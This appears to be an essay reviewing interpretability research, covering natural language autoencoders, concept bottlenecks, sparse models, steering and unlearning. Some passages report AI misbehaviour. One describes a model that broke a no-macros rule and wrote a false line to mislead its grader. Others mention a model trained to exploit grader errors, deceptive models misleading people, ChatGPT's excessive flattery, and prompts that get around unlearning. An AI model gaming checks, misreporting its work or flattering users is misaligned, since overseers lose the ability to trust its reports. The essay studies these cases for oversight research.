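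Another comparison suggests that the word for "likely" captured more than brevity. When the researchers asked only for answers with more numbers, 10% of the answers were likely and 5% were short. When they asked for answers that were both numerical and likely, 24% were likely and only 4% were short. A user who saw only these results wouldn't know what else the word captured.

### Asking the model what its word means

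To get the descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word, such as what kind of answers the word refers to. Gemini-2.5-Flash then condensed the replies into a single instruction. The researchers were surprised that Gemma could describe the words, because it had been shown only answers that fitted them, never descriptions. Since the descriptions might have been made up, the researchers tested each one by using it in place of the word, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

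When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence word, its list included "lack". They then asked it for "a lack answer" to various questions, and its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because models respond to it as a request for brevity and people wouldn't.

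A description can therefore pass plug-in evaluation without helping anyone understand the concept. The description of the wrong-answer word has a similar problem. It instructed the model to be confused or unhelpful and to reply with random words or strings of characters. Such replies are certainly wrong, so the description closed more than the whole gap. But someone who learned the concept from it would expect gibberish and might not recognize a fluent answer with a false date as an example of the concept.

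### Translating activations into English

Researchers have to choose a behaviour and collect examples of it to train a neologism. Often they don't know which concept to look for, and want to find out what a model is representing at some point in a text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

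A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train both networks together to reduce the squared distance between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one:

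$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h)) \rVert^2$$

AV stands for activation verbalizer and AR for activation reconstructor. To make the error easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the autoencoder has removed 70% of the error, so it scores 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

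At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had given a passage and asked what a language model must be thinking about at the point where the passage ends. The verbalizer's explanations thus started as imitations of Opus's guesses about another model. This training brought the reconstruction score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

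The explanations have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. In one such conversation the user mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian before that point, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. They began to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. Unlike a probe, the explanations didn't require anyone to think of looking for Russian beforehand.

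### Why good reconstruction doesn't make an explanation true

The explanations also contain false statements. For example, when the input is about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king the text never mentions. People discussing the method on forums quote an error rate of 35% to 75%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are less exact. They write that the verbalizers make false claims about the input "at a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. They also found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about specific details, so the error rate depends heavily on which claims one counts.

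Training doesn't prevent this, because the reconstructor only needs enough information to work out which activation to rebuild. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cats" whenever a passage was about dogs and "dogs" whenever it was about cats. The reconstructor could learn to swap them back and rebuild every activation perfectly, even though every explanation was wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to identify an activation, and that a text can do this while describing the activation wrongly.

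Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the two networks had developed a private code. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and found that reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but the tests wouldn't reveal the swap of cats and dogs, because translating a false statement doesn't correct it, and the reconstructor could still swap the animals back.

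A systematic swap seems unlikely, since most of the false claims were related to the text. A more likely problem is that details hardly affect the score. If nearly all of the recoverable information in an activation concerns the theme of a passage, naming the wrong king barely lowers the score. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true ones harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

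In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured the problem more directly on one publicly released autoencoder. One explanation beat another if the reconstructor could use it to produce a closer match to the real activation. The verbalizer's explanations beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. They beat copies of themselves with one claim falsified only 60.2% of the time. That is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points.

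But Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's own explanations were true. If some of the replaced claims were already false, the test sometimes compared one false claim with another, and the reconstructor can't be expected to prefer either. The true figure could be better than 60%, though the result fits what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found when they deleted claims.

Training an autoencoder for longer doesn't reliably improve its explanations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested them at intervals during training. In one test, the model answered a maths problem immediately, and a judge checked whether the explanation mentioned a technique that the model could plausibly have used. In another, the explanation had to indicate when a passage was written. Scores on both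 tests rose early in training and then fell, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding the verbalizer for true claims and penalizing it for false ones. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague, which is an easy way to avoid errors, but doing it only for the last 50 steps made them substantially more accurate without making them much vaguer. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from the activation, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction, which researchers can also inspect. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 more of the details than the strongest existing method.

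These improvements concern claims about the model's input text, which researchers can check. Researchers care more about the model's inner state, but they usually have no way to check claims about it. Bazzani and Mossing's scheme neither rewarded nor penalized such claims, so an autoencoder could become very reliable about kings and dynasties while its claims about the model's motives stayed as doubtful as before.

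Still, explanations can convey information that the model can't give when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to work out the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. With almost every phrasing of the question, it did better from the autoencoder's explanations than from the text itself. Qwen's activations evidently contained information from the text that it couldn't use in an ordinary answer. But this knowledge isn't beyond human reach, and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

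### What can a model put into words?

If a model can't state some of what it represents, people can't learn that part by asking. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, examines which representations a model can and can't put into words. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later.

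Suppose increasing one number in an activation by 0.1 raises the model's score for the word "France" by 0.2 in one context and by 0.4 in another. The effect per unit is 2 in the first context and 4 in the second, an average of 3. The lens computes averages like this for every number in the activation at once:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

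The fraction is the rate at which a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the final layer's activation at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers average this rate over 1,000 prompts to filter out effects peculiar to one context. They then multiply any activation from that layer by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation disposes the model to say.

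In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five, but at intermediate layers the lens produced words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

The researchers call the set of these word-like representations the J-space. They found that only a few of them are strongly active at a time, and that most of the features a model represents lie outside the J-space. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The model can use a single J-space representation for many purposes. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the example of "France", which the model can use to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

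The part of its processing that a model can put into words seems to be the part it uses for deliberate reasoning, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from a model by talking to it. But if the idea behind something like move 37 lies in the much larger body of processing that the model can't report, asking the model won't reveal it. People have the same limitation, as when native speakers produce grammatical sentences without being able to state the rules.

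The lens has a narrower limitation that supports Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's argument better than the neologism experiments do. It can only output tokens in the model's vocabulary, so a concept without a word would appear, at best, as a collection of loosely related words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of readout to phrases by comparing candidate phrases with the activation. That covers many more concepts, but each candidate still consists of existing words. A natural language autoencoder can write whole sentences and might describe a new concept, but because it can write anything, it can also make up false details.

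### Letting the model do the teaching

Kim and colleagues propose agentic interpretability, in which a language model helps its user understand it through conversation. The model should offer clarifications and suggest things to explore without waiting for the right question. The conversation should take many turns, so that misunderstandings can be noticed. The user and the language model should also build mental models of each other. The language model keeps track of what the user knows and finds confusing, while the user gradually learns to anticipate the language model's behavior.

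The chess example shows why a machine teacher needs information about its student. A language model with AlphaZero's knowledge might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It could then choose puzzles slightly beyond the player's ability and answer questions. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had only positions and lines of play to learn from.

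Kim and colleagues contrast this with inspective interpretability, which examines the model's internals without relying on its cooperation. They concede that inspective methods may work better where safety is at stake, because a deceptive model could mislead the person learning from it, and a conversation may miss important behaviour even when the model is honest. But they argue that most advanced models don't consistently show severe, overt deception, so people should learn what they can from them while that remains true.

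They made that argument in 2025, and it looks weaker now. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview in which the model had instructions not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its script saying it hadn't. According to the autoencoder's explanations, the model meant the line to mislead a grader. The explanations may be wrong about the motive, but the line was false. Someone learning from this model would want a way to check what it said.

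For such cases, Kim and colleagues suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers would question the model while disabling or amplifying parts of it, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with changes the researchers could observe. This seems sensible, but the researchers would need to know which parts to disturb and what effect to expect, so most of the protection against deception would come from inspective work.

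A conversation also leaves nothing that other people can examine, unlike a diagram of a mechanism. Kim and colleagues answer that the model can end by writing a report, which users can check against their own understanding. That would help people compare what they understood, but the report comes from the same model and could repeat its earlier mistakes.

Kim and colleagues regard evaluation as the main difficulty. The user's replies shape the conversation, so no two people receive the same explanation, and researchers can't easily repeat an experiment or change one thing at a time. The group suggests using language models as stand-ins for human students during development, and people for the final tests. But in the "lack" experiment, Gemini responded to Gemma's strange synonym as if it were a good word for "brief", so a stand-in student could pass a lesson that would baffle a person.

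Kola Ayonrinde makes a related case for teaching in *Position: Interpretability is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (2025). An explanation should be faithful to the model, but its recipient must also understand it. A new word's embedding, for example, affects the model just as the training examples required, but a person can learn nothing by reading its numbers. Ayonrinde argues that researchers have concentrated on faithfulness. If the person lacks the necessary concepts, researchers can use the model's representations to teach them, either before the explanation or through a Socratic dialogue during it.

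### Tests that separate learning from a plausible story

Kim and colleagues suggest measuring a person's understanding of a model by how well the person can predict its behavior. For example, after a lesson on which kinds of answers a model rates highly, the person guesses how it will rate new ones. The guesses need a baseline, because people can often predict a model fairly well from common sense alone.

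Early results on prediction are disappointing. Bazzani and Mossing report that Karvonen and colleagues tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and that natural language autoencoders and several other methods that use activations gave no advantage over reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, even a perfectly truthful description of an activation would not let a reader predict such changes.

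Another test is whether the learner can solve new tasks, and it matters whether the learner still has the tool while solving them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in an automated grader. Agents with an autoencoder could find this root cause without seeing any of the training data, at least when the autoencoder read a suitable layer. Agents given a sparse autoencoder instead, which represents activations using a few items from a large learned dictionary, didn't reliably do better than agents without one.

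That is good evidence that natural language autoencoders are useful. But the agents consulted the tool throughout, so the test didn't measure whether they had learned anything from it. The grandmasters had to solve their last puzzles without AlphaZero's help. The autoencoder also started as a copy of the model under investigation, whose training data included text about the grader's errors. Some of what the verbalizer wrote could therefore have come from that training and not from the activation it was given.

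Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The autoencoder's explanation suggested that the model had planned this rhyme before starting the line. The researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse and used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activations, a technique called steering. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were strange.

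Perhaps the added vector made the model more likely to say "mouse" without any plan being involved. Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did without steering or with a random vector, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. The researchers acknowledge that the behaviour is brittle, and they couldn't reproduce the original setup on Anthropic's public service.

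An intervention like this tests only one claim in an explanation, and the rest may still be invented. The edited passage about the rabbit, for example, also contained lines of verse that weren't in the prompt. This is why *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges the truth of each claim separately rather than the explanation as a whole.

None of these experiments tested whether a person had learned anything from the words. To find out, researchers could show three groups of people the same examples of a model's behaviour. One group would also get the real explanation, another would get a false one that was just as fluent and detailed, and the third would get only the examples. Everyone would then predict how the model responds to new prompts, before and after an intervention that the real explanation bears on. If all three groups did equally well, the real explanation added nothing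 to what people learned from the examples, however convincing it seemed.

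## How can a model be held to human concepts, and what is lost?

When people can't tell whether they have understood a model, they can try restricting it to concepts they already understand. Engineers can build this restriction into the model's design or change a trained model's activations or weights. They can also use a model's internals to guide its training, though this raises separate problems. Any of these constraints may make the model less accurate and may remove something it had learned that people didn't know.

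### Adding up curves that people can read

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression for real patients, because a program that learned readable rules had produced an alarming rule that people with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

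In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain that this was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive. The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't find out what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too.

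Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, and trained a generalised additive model (GAM) on it. A GAM learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is one fact about the patient, such as age, and $f_j$ is the curve that turns it into a risk score. $\beta_0$ is the baseline score, and $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the predicted probability of death. The function $g$ converts that probability into log odds, the scale on which the scores add up. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line.

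About 10% of the patients died, which corresponds to a baseline score of −2.2. Suppose a patient's asthma contributes −0.3 and every other curve contributes 0. Her total score is −2.5, which means a 7.6% risk of death. A doctor who knows why the asthma curve is wrong can redraw it to contribute +0.3. Her total becomes −1.9, a 13% risk, and the other curves don't change.

The real GAM also rated asthma as protective, but anyone reading its curves could see and correct this. It rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective too, probably because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s researchers hadn't known about these other two patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract describing the same work, explains that the rule-learning program had found no rules about chest pain or heart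 disease. So the researchers had been right to worry about what else the networks had learned.

Separate curves can't capture interactions between inputs. In the pneumonia data, for example, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) reported that standard GAMs were significantly less accurate than models that allow interactions, and suggested adding terms for a few pairs of inputs, which people can read as heat maps. With ten such pairs, the pneumonia model had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees, a much less readable method. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them at around 0.86, so the readable model lost almost no accuracy.

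This worked because doctors already had a name for each of the 46 inputs. They would learn nothing from a curve for each pixel of an X-ray. Large models are also hard to check. Caruana and colleagues trained a similar model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They examined only the terms that mattered most for particular patients. In a model that large, a dangerous curve could go unnoticed for a long time.

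Since the asthma pattern is real, a corrected model should score slightly worse on other patients from the same hospitals, even though its advice would be safer. Before deleting the curve, doctors could learn from it that intensive care works very well for these patients. But they might also delete a curve merely because it looks odd. The risk from age jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86, and Caruana and colleagues can't say whether the jumps reflect retirement, the way doctors treat the very old, or a quirk of the model. Smoothing them away could therefore remove either an error or useful knowledge.

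### Putting named concepts in the middle

For inputs like images, engineers can make the model name what it sees before it answers. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, whose authors include Been Kim, split a network into two parts. One part, $g$, turns an input $x$ into scores for concepts that people have chosen, and the other, $f$, predicts the answer from those scores alone:

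$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is a grade for the severity of arthritis. If the model mistakes a smudge for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct its score for bone spurs, and the grade changes accordingly.

Koh and colleagues used ten concepts for knee X-rays and found no loss of accuracy, probably because radiologists assign the grade using those same concepts, so the list leaves little out. For photographs of 200 bird species, they used 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. A standard network had an error rate of 17.5%, compared with 24% for a bottleneck model whose two parts were trained separately, so the standard network was evidently using something that wasn't on the list. Training both parts together reduced the bottleneck model's error rate to 19.9%.

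That improvement may not be as good as it looks, because a concept's score can carry information unrelated to the concept, a problem researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. Neither concept was true of any image, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

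This can happen because the scores are probabilities. Suppose a 9 scores 0.10 for "is 4", because it looks a little like a 4, and a 0 scores 0.01. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the second network can learn that 0.10 suggests a 9 and therefore an odd number. Mahinpei and colleagues got this result even though the first network had never been trained on odd and even digits. Rounding every score to yes or no removes much of this information, but they found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could still capture a surprising amount about the images.

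Leakage makes a bottleneck's explanations misleading. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model deciding whether a person is male encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Someone reading the scores would think the model relied on the person's age. Leakage doesn't lower the model's accuracy, so it is hard to notice.

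Measuring leakage doesn't settle whether a bottleneck works, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the answer, and about each other, than the true concepts do. One design had the least leakage, scoring almost zero on both measures, but only because it has no real bottleneck and predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

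*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having. People can rarely list every concept a task requires, and a strict bottleneck can't use anything they leave out. A strict model with only 22 bird concepts identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.3% for a model that also had 500 unnamed numbers.

Such a model may not use the named concepts, in which case correcting them does nothing. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga set the named concepts to their true values during training and penalized the model for any errors it still made. The resulting model responded well to corrections. For each species, he also compared the five concepts or numbers with the largest weights in the two models. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two strict models share when they start from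 different random weights.

That is good evidence that the model uses the named concepts in a familiar way. But most of the 26-point gain must come from information outside those concepts, and 500 small weights can add up to a large effect. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) objects similarly to another leaky design, arguing that its richer representations tend to amplify leakage and may make it less interpretable than a standard bottleneck. If a hospital removed asthma from a leaky model's list of concepts, the unnamed numbers could still carry that information. So Espinosa Zarlenga's approach is much more useful for giving the model information than for making sure that it isn't using something.

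In Kim's terms, a strict bottleneck keeps M − H out of the model's answers, along with any human concepts that nobody listed. Leakage lets some of this information back in unlabelled. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage to check the list of concepts. If the concept probabilities predict the answer much better than the yes-or-no concepts do, the list is probably missing something, and experts can look for it.

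### Do people make better decisions with a bottleneck?

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this on 705 people. Participants in one study classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and those in the other classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Some people worked alone, some saw the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could change the concepts and watch the answer update.

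| Support | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw the concepts did significantly better than people who worked alone, but not significantly better overall than people who saw only the model's answer. The concepts did help when the model was wrong about an email. In those cases, people who could see but not edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

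About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. Excluding these people raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, which is barely significantly better than the accuracy of people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). People who bother to edit may be trying harder, though Bogani and colleagues point out that the same exclusion made no difference for emails. They think bottlenecks help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to check. People can more easily agree on whether a sparrow has a striped chest than on whether an email has an "operational tone".

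### Fewer connections, with no list of concepts

Engineers can also make a model easier to read without choosing its concepts. In an ordinary language model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron draws on almost all of its inputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

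They then looked for the smallest part of each model, called a circuit, that could do a simple task. One task was to end a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one sparse model, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies that information to the end of the string. The whole circuit has nine connections. On average across 20 tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense (ordinary) models that predicted code equally well.

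The circuits also helped the researchers predict mistakes. One model determined how to close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close it wrongly. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in dense models of similar ability, so constraining one model taught people something about others.

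A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the model easier to read but less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and capability, but Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to ever match the best dense ones, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

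The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and still spent about a day on each. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights make sense individually, far more than in a dense model, which should help automate this work.

Unlike a bottleneck, a sparse model can represent any concept, including one that people have never thought of, and people would have a better chance of finding it there than in a dense model. The circuits found so far involve familiar things such as quotation marks and brackets. Researchers looking for knowledge that people lack would need sparse models that outperform people at something, which seems a long way off given how much compute these models currently take.

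### Changing the activations of a finished model

Most of the models that people use are dense and already trained. The simplest way to constrain one is by steering, as in the experiment with the rabbit and the mouse:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the concept vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the change. If $h$ is (3, 4), $v$ is (1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 2, the new activation is (5, 4). A negative $\alpha$ weakens the concept.

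To remove the concept's direction altogether, engineers use a projection, which subtracts however much of the concept vector the activation contains:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

For the same activation and vector, $h \cdot v$ is 3 and $v \cdot v$ is 1, so the projection subtracts 3 × (1, 0) and leaves (0, 4).

Steering with $\alpha = -3$ would also give (0, 4), but the two methods treat other inputs differently. Suppose another input produces (1, 4). Steering turns it into (−2, 4), so the first numbers of the two activations still differ by 2, and later layers can still distinguish the inputs by this concept. The projection removes that difference by turning both activations into (0, 4).

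Either method can disturb other concepts. Suppose we want to remove the concept represented by (1, 1) and keep the one represented by (0, 1). The projection turns (3, 4) into (−0.5, 0.5), which cuts the second concept's score from 4 to 0.5. This wouldn't happen if the two vectors were at right angles. But many researchers suspect that networks represent more concepts than a layer has numbers, and in that case the vectors can't all be at right angles to each other.

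A projection can also miss part of a concept. *MPSelectTune* (2026) describes research on this problem, including methods that find a whole set of directions to remove and methods for concepts that linear directions can't capture. Suppose a layer produces (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when a concept is present, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it's absent. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates these cases, so a linear probe can't detect the concept, and a method that removes only what linear probes can read leaves the activations unchanged. A later layer could still recover the concept by multiplying the two numbers.

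Gao and colleagues used a sparse model to find out what to steer in a dense one. They trained the two together, along with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In the sparse model, they found the activation that encoded the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These experiments don't establish how reliably steering works in general.

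### Removing knowledge and hiding it

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain that information. Suppressing a behaviour stops the model from producing it, but knowledge is removed only if nobody can extract it by any method. A projection falls between the two. It deletes a concept from one layer's activations while the model runs but leaves the weights that produced the concept unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the projection.

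*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) distinguishes suppression from removal in terms of information. It divides a language model into a backbone, which builds up the activations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. If engineers make the decoder insensitive to a fact, the model's output may contain almost no information about it. But changing the decoder can't erase the fact from the activations, because they depend only on the backbone. This proves that suppressing a fact isn't enough to remove it. Removal may still be possible, though, since engineers can also change the backbone.

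Removal is hard in practice, though. *SoK* (2025), a survey of "unlearning" methods for language models, says that true removal is hard to guarantee and often requires changing all of a model's weights, which may make the model less useful. It therefore describes suppression as the more pragmatic option.

True removal may also take away abilities that people want to keep. A model is usually said to have unlearned some data if it is equivalent to a model that never trained on that data. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) points out that the unlearned model must then also lose any abilities that came from the data. Suppose a model learned to reason about chemical reactions partly from papers on nerve agents. If engineers remove the content of the papers but keep all of the reasoning, the model may be safer, but it hasn't unlearned the papers under this definition.

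Recent work suggests that knowledge often remains in a model after attempts to remove it. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) cites several studies in which people recovered such knowledge by rephrasing their questions or by designing prompts to get around the unlearning. It suggests that training a model to forget a fact may change how the model retrieves it without deleting it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) notes that erased concepts can also resurface in image generators.

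Two other papers try to locate the knowledge that remains. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) argues that "cover layers" mask knowledge that other layers still contain. Its method moves the blocks that hold the most of this knowledge back into the original model, which disrupts the masking. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) argues that most methods edit a model's middle layers and overlook its word embeddings, which could make it easier for the model to relearn a concept. Its method also edits the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary per concept.

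Both papers propose a remedy for the failures they describe, so other researchers should test the remedies. A demanding test is to retrain the model on some of the removed facts and ask it about the rest. If the other facts come back, the weights must still have contained them. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* reports that its method resists retraining attacks better than earlier methods, but a better attack may still succeed.

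Even suppression can damage a model. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop a model reproducing a particular song or book. The person making the request doesn't know which documents, quotations and near-copies in the training data the model learned the text from, so somebody has to choose what to train the model to forget. Their best procedure suppressed the requested text almost completely, but it also made the models worse on material that nobody had asked to suppress, and some models lost general ability.

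### When is a predictable model worth the loss?

Attempts to remove an idea from a model often fail, which helps researchers who want to learn from it. If engineers only suppress an idea like the one behind move 37, researchers can still look for it in the weights. Even if removal works, they can study a saved copy of the original model. But a model with a strict bottleneck never uses the idea in its answers, so researchers may not notice that anything is missing unless they also train an unconstrained model for comparison.

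Keeping a copy doesn't help the people who rely on the constrained model in the meantime, some of whom get worse answers if it is less accurate. On the dataset where the gap was widest, the pneumonia networks wrongly ranked about 14% of pairs made up of one patient who died and one who survived, compared with 23% for logistic regression. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway, accepting a large loss of measured accuracy that could have meant sending home some patients who needed to stay.

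They had a good reason, however. The networks' accuracy was measured on patients who had received the usual care, and hospitals would have used the predictions to change that care. For anyone whose low risk depended on aggressive treatment, a more accurate prediction could have led to a worse decision. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but the researchers could see the weight and change it. When mistakes can kill people and testing on past data can't reveal them, it can be right to accept a less accurate model that people can check.

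This argument is weaker when a readable model is nearly as accurate, because people then have little to give up. It is also weaker when mistakes do little harm, as in Go, where restricting a program to human concepts would remove most of the reason to study it. The argument also assumes that people can predict what the constrained model will do, but a leaky bottleneck or a model with hidden knowledge may look predictable while relying on things nobody has checked.

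A hospital could run both models but act only on the predictions of the corrected GAM. The neural network would disagree with it about patients with asthma, for example, and doctors could investigate why. Some disagreements would turn out to be the network's errors, as with asthma, and others might come from something the network had learned that doctors didn't know.

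## Should knowledge of a model's internals be used to shape its training?

By the time engineers edit a finished model, it has already learned things from its training data that nobody intended. In April 2025, for example, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the problem only became clear from users' reports after release, although OpenAI's expert testers had felt beforehand that something was off. Developers usually handle such surprises by training, testing, adjusting the data and training again. Goodfire wants to look at what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep, an approach it calls intentional design.

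### Choosing what to learn from an example

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* illustrates the approach with a text of basic arithmetic written in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time.

For each example, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if the numbers inside it changed slightly. It then adjusts the model to reduce the error. To find out what an adjustment would teach, Goodfire compares the gradient at one layer with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which have labels in plain English. Each feature $i$ gets a score:

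$$s_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}\,(f_i \cdot g_t)$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_{i,t}$ is how active the feature is at token $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient at that token, and $T$ is the number of tokens.

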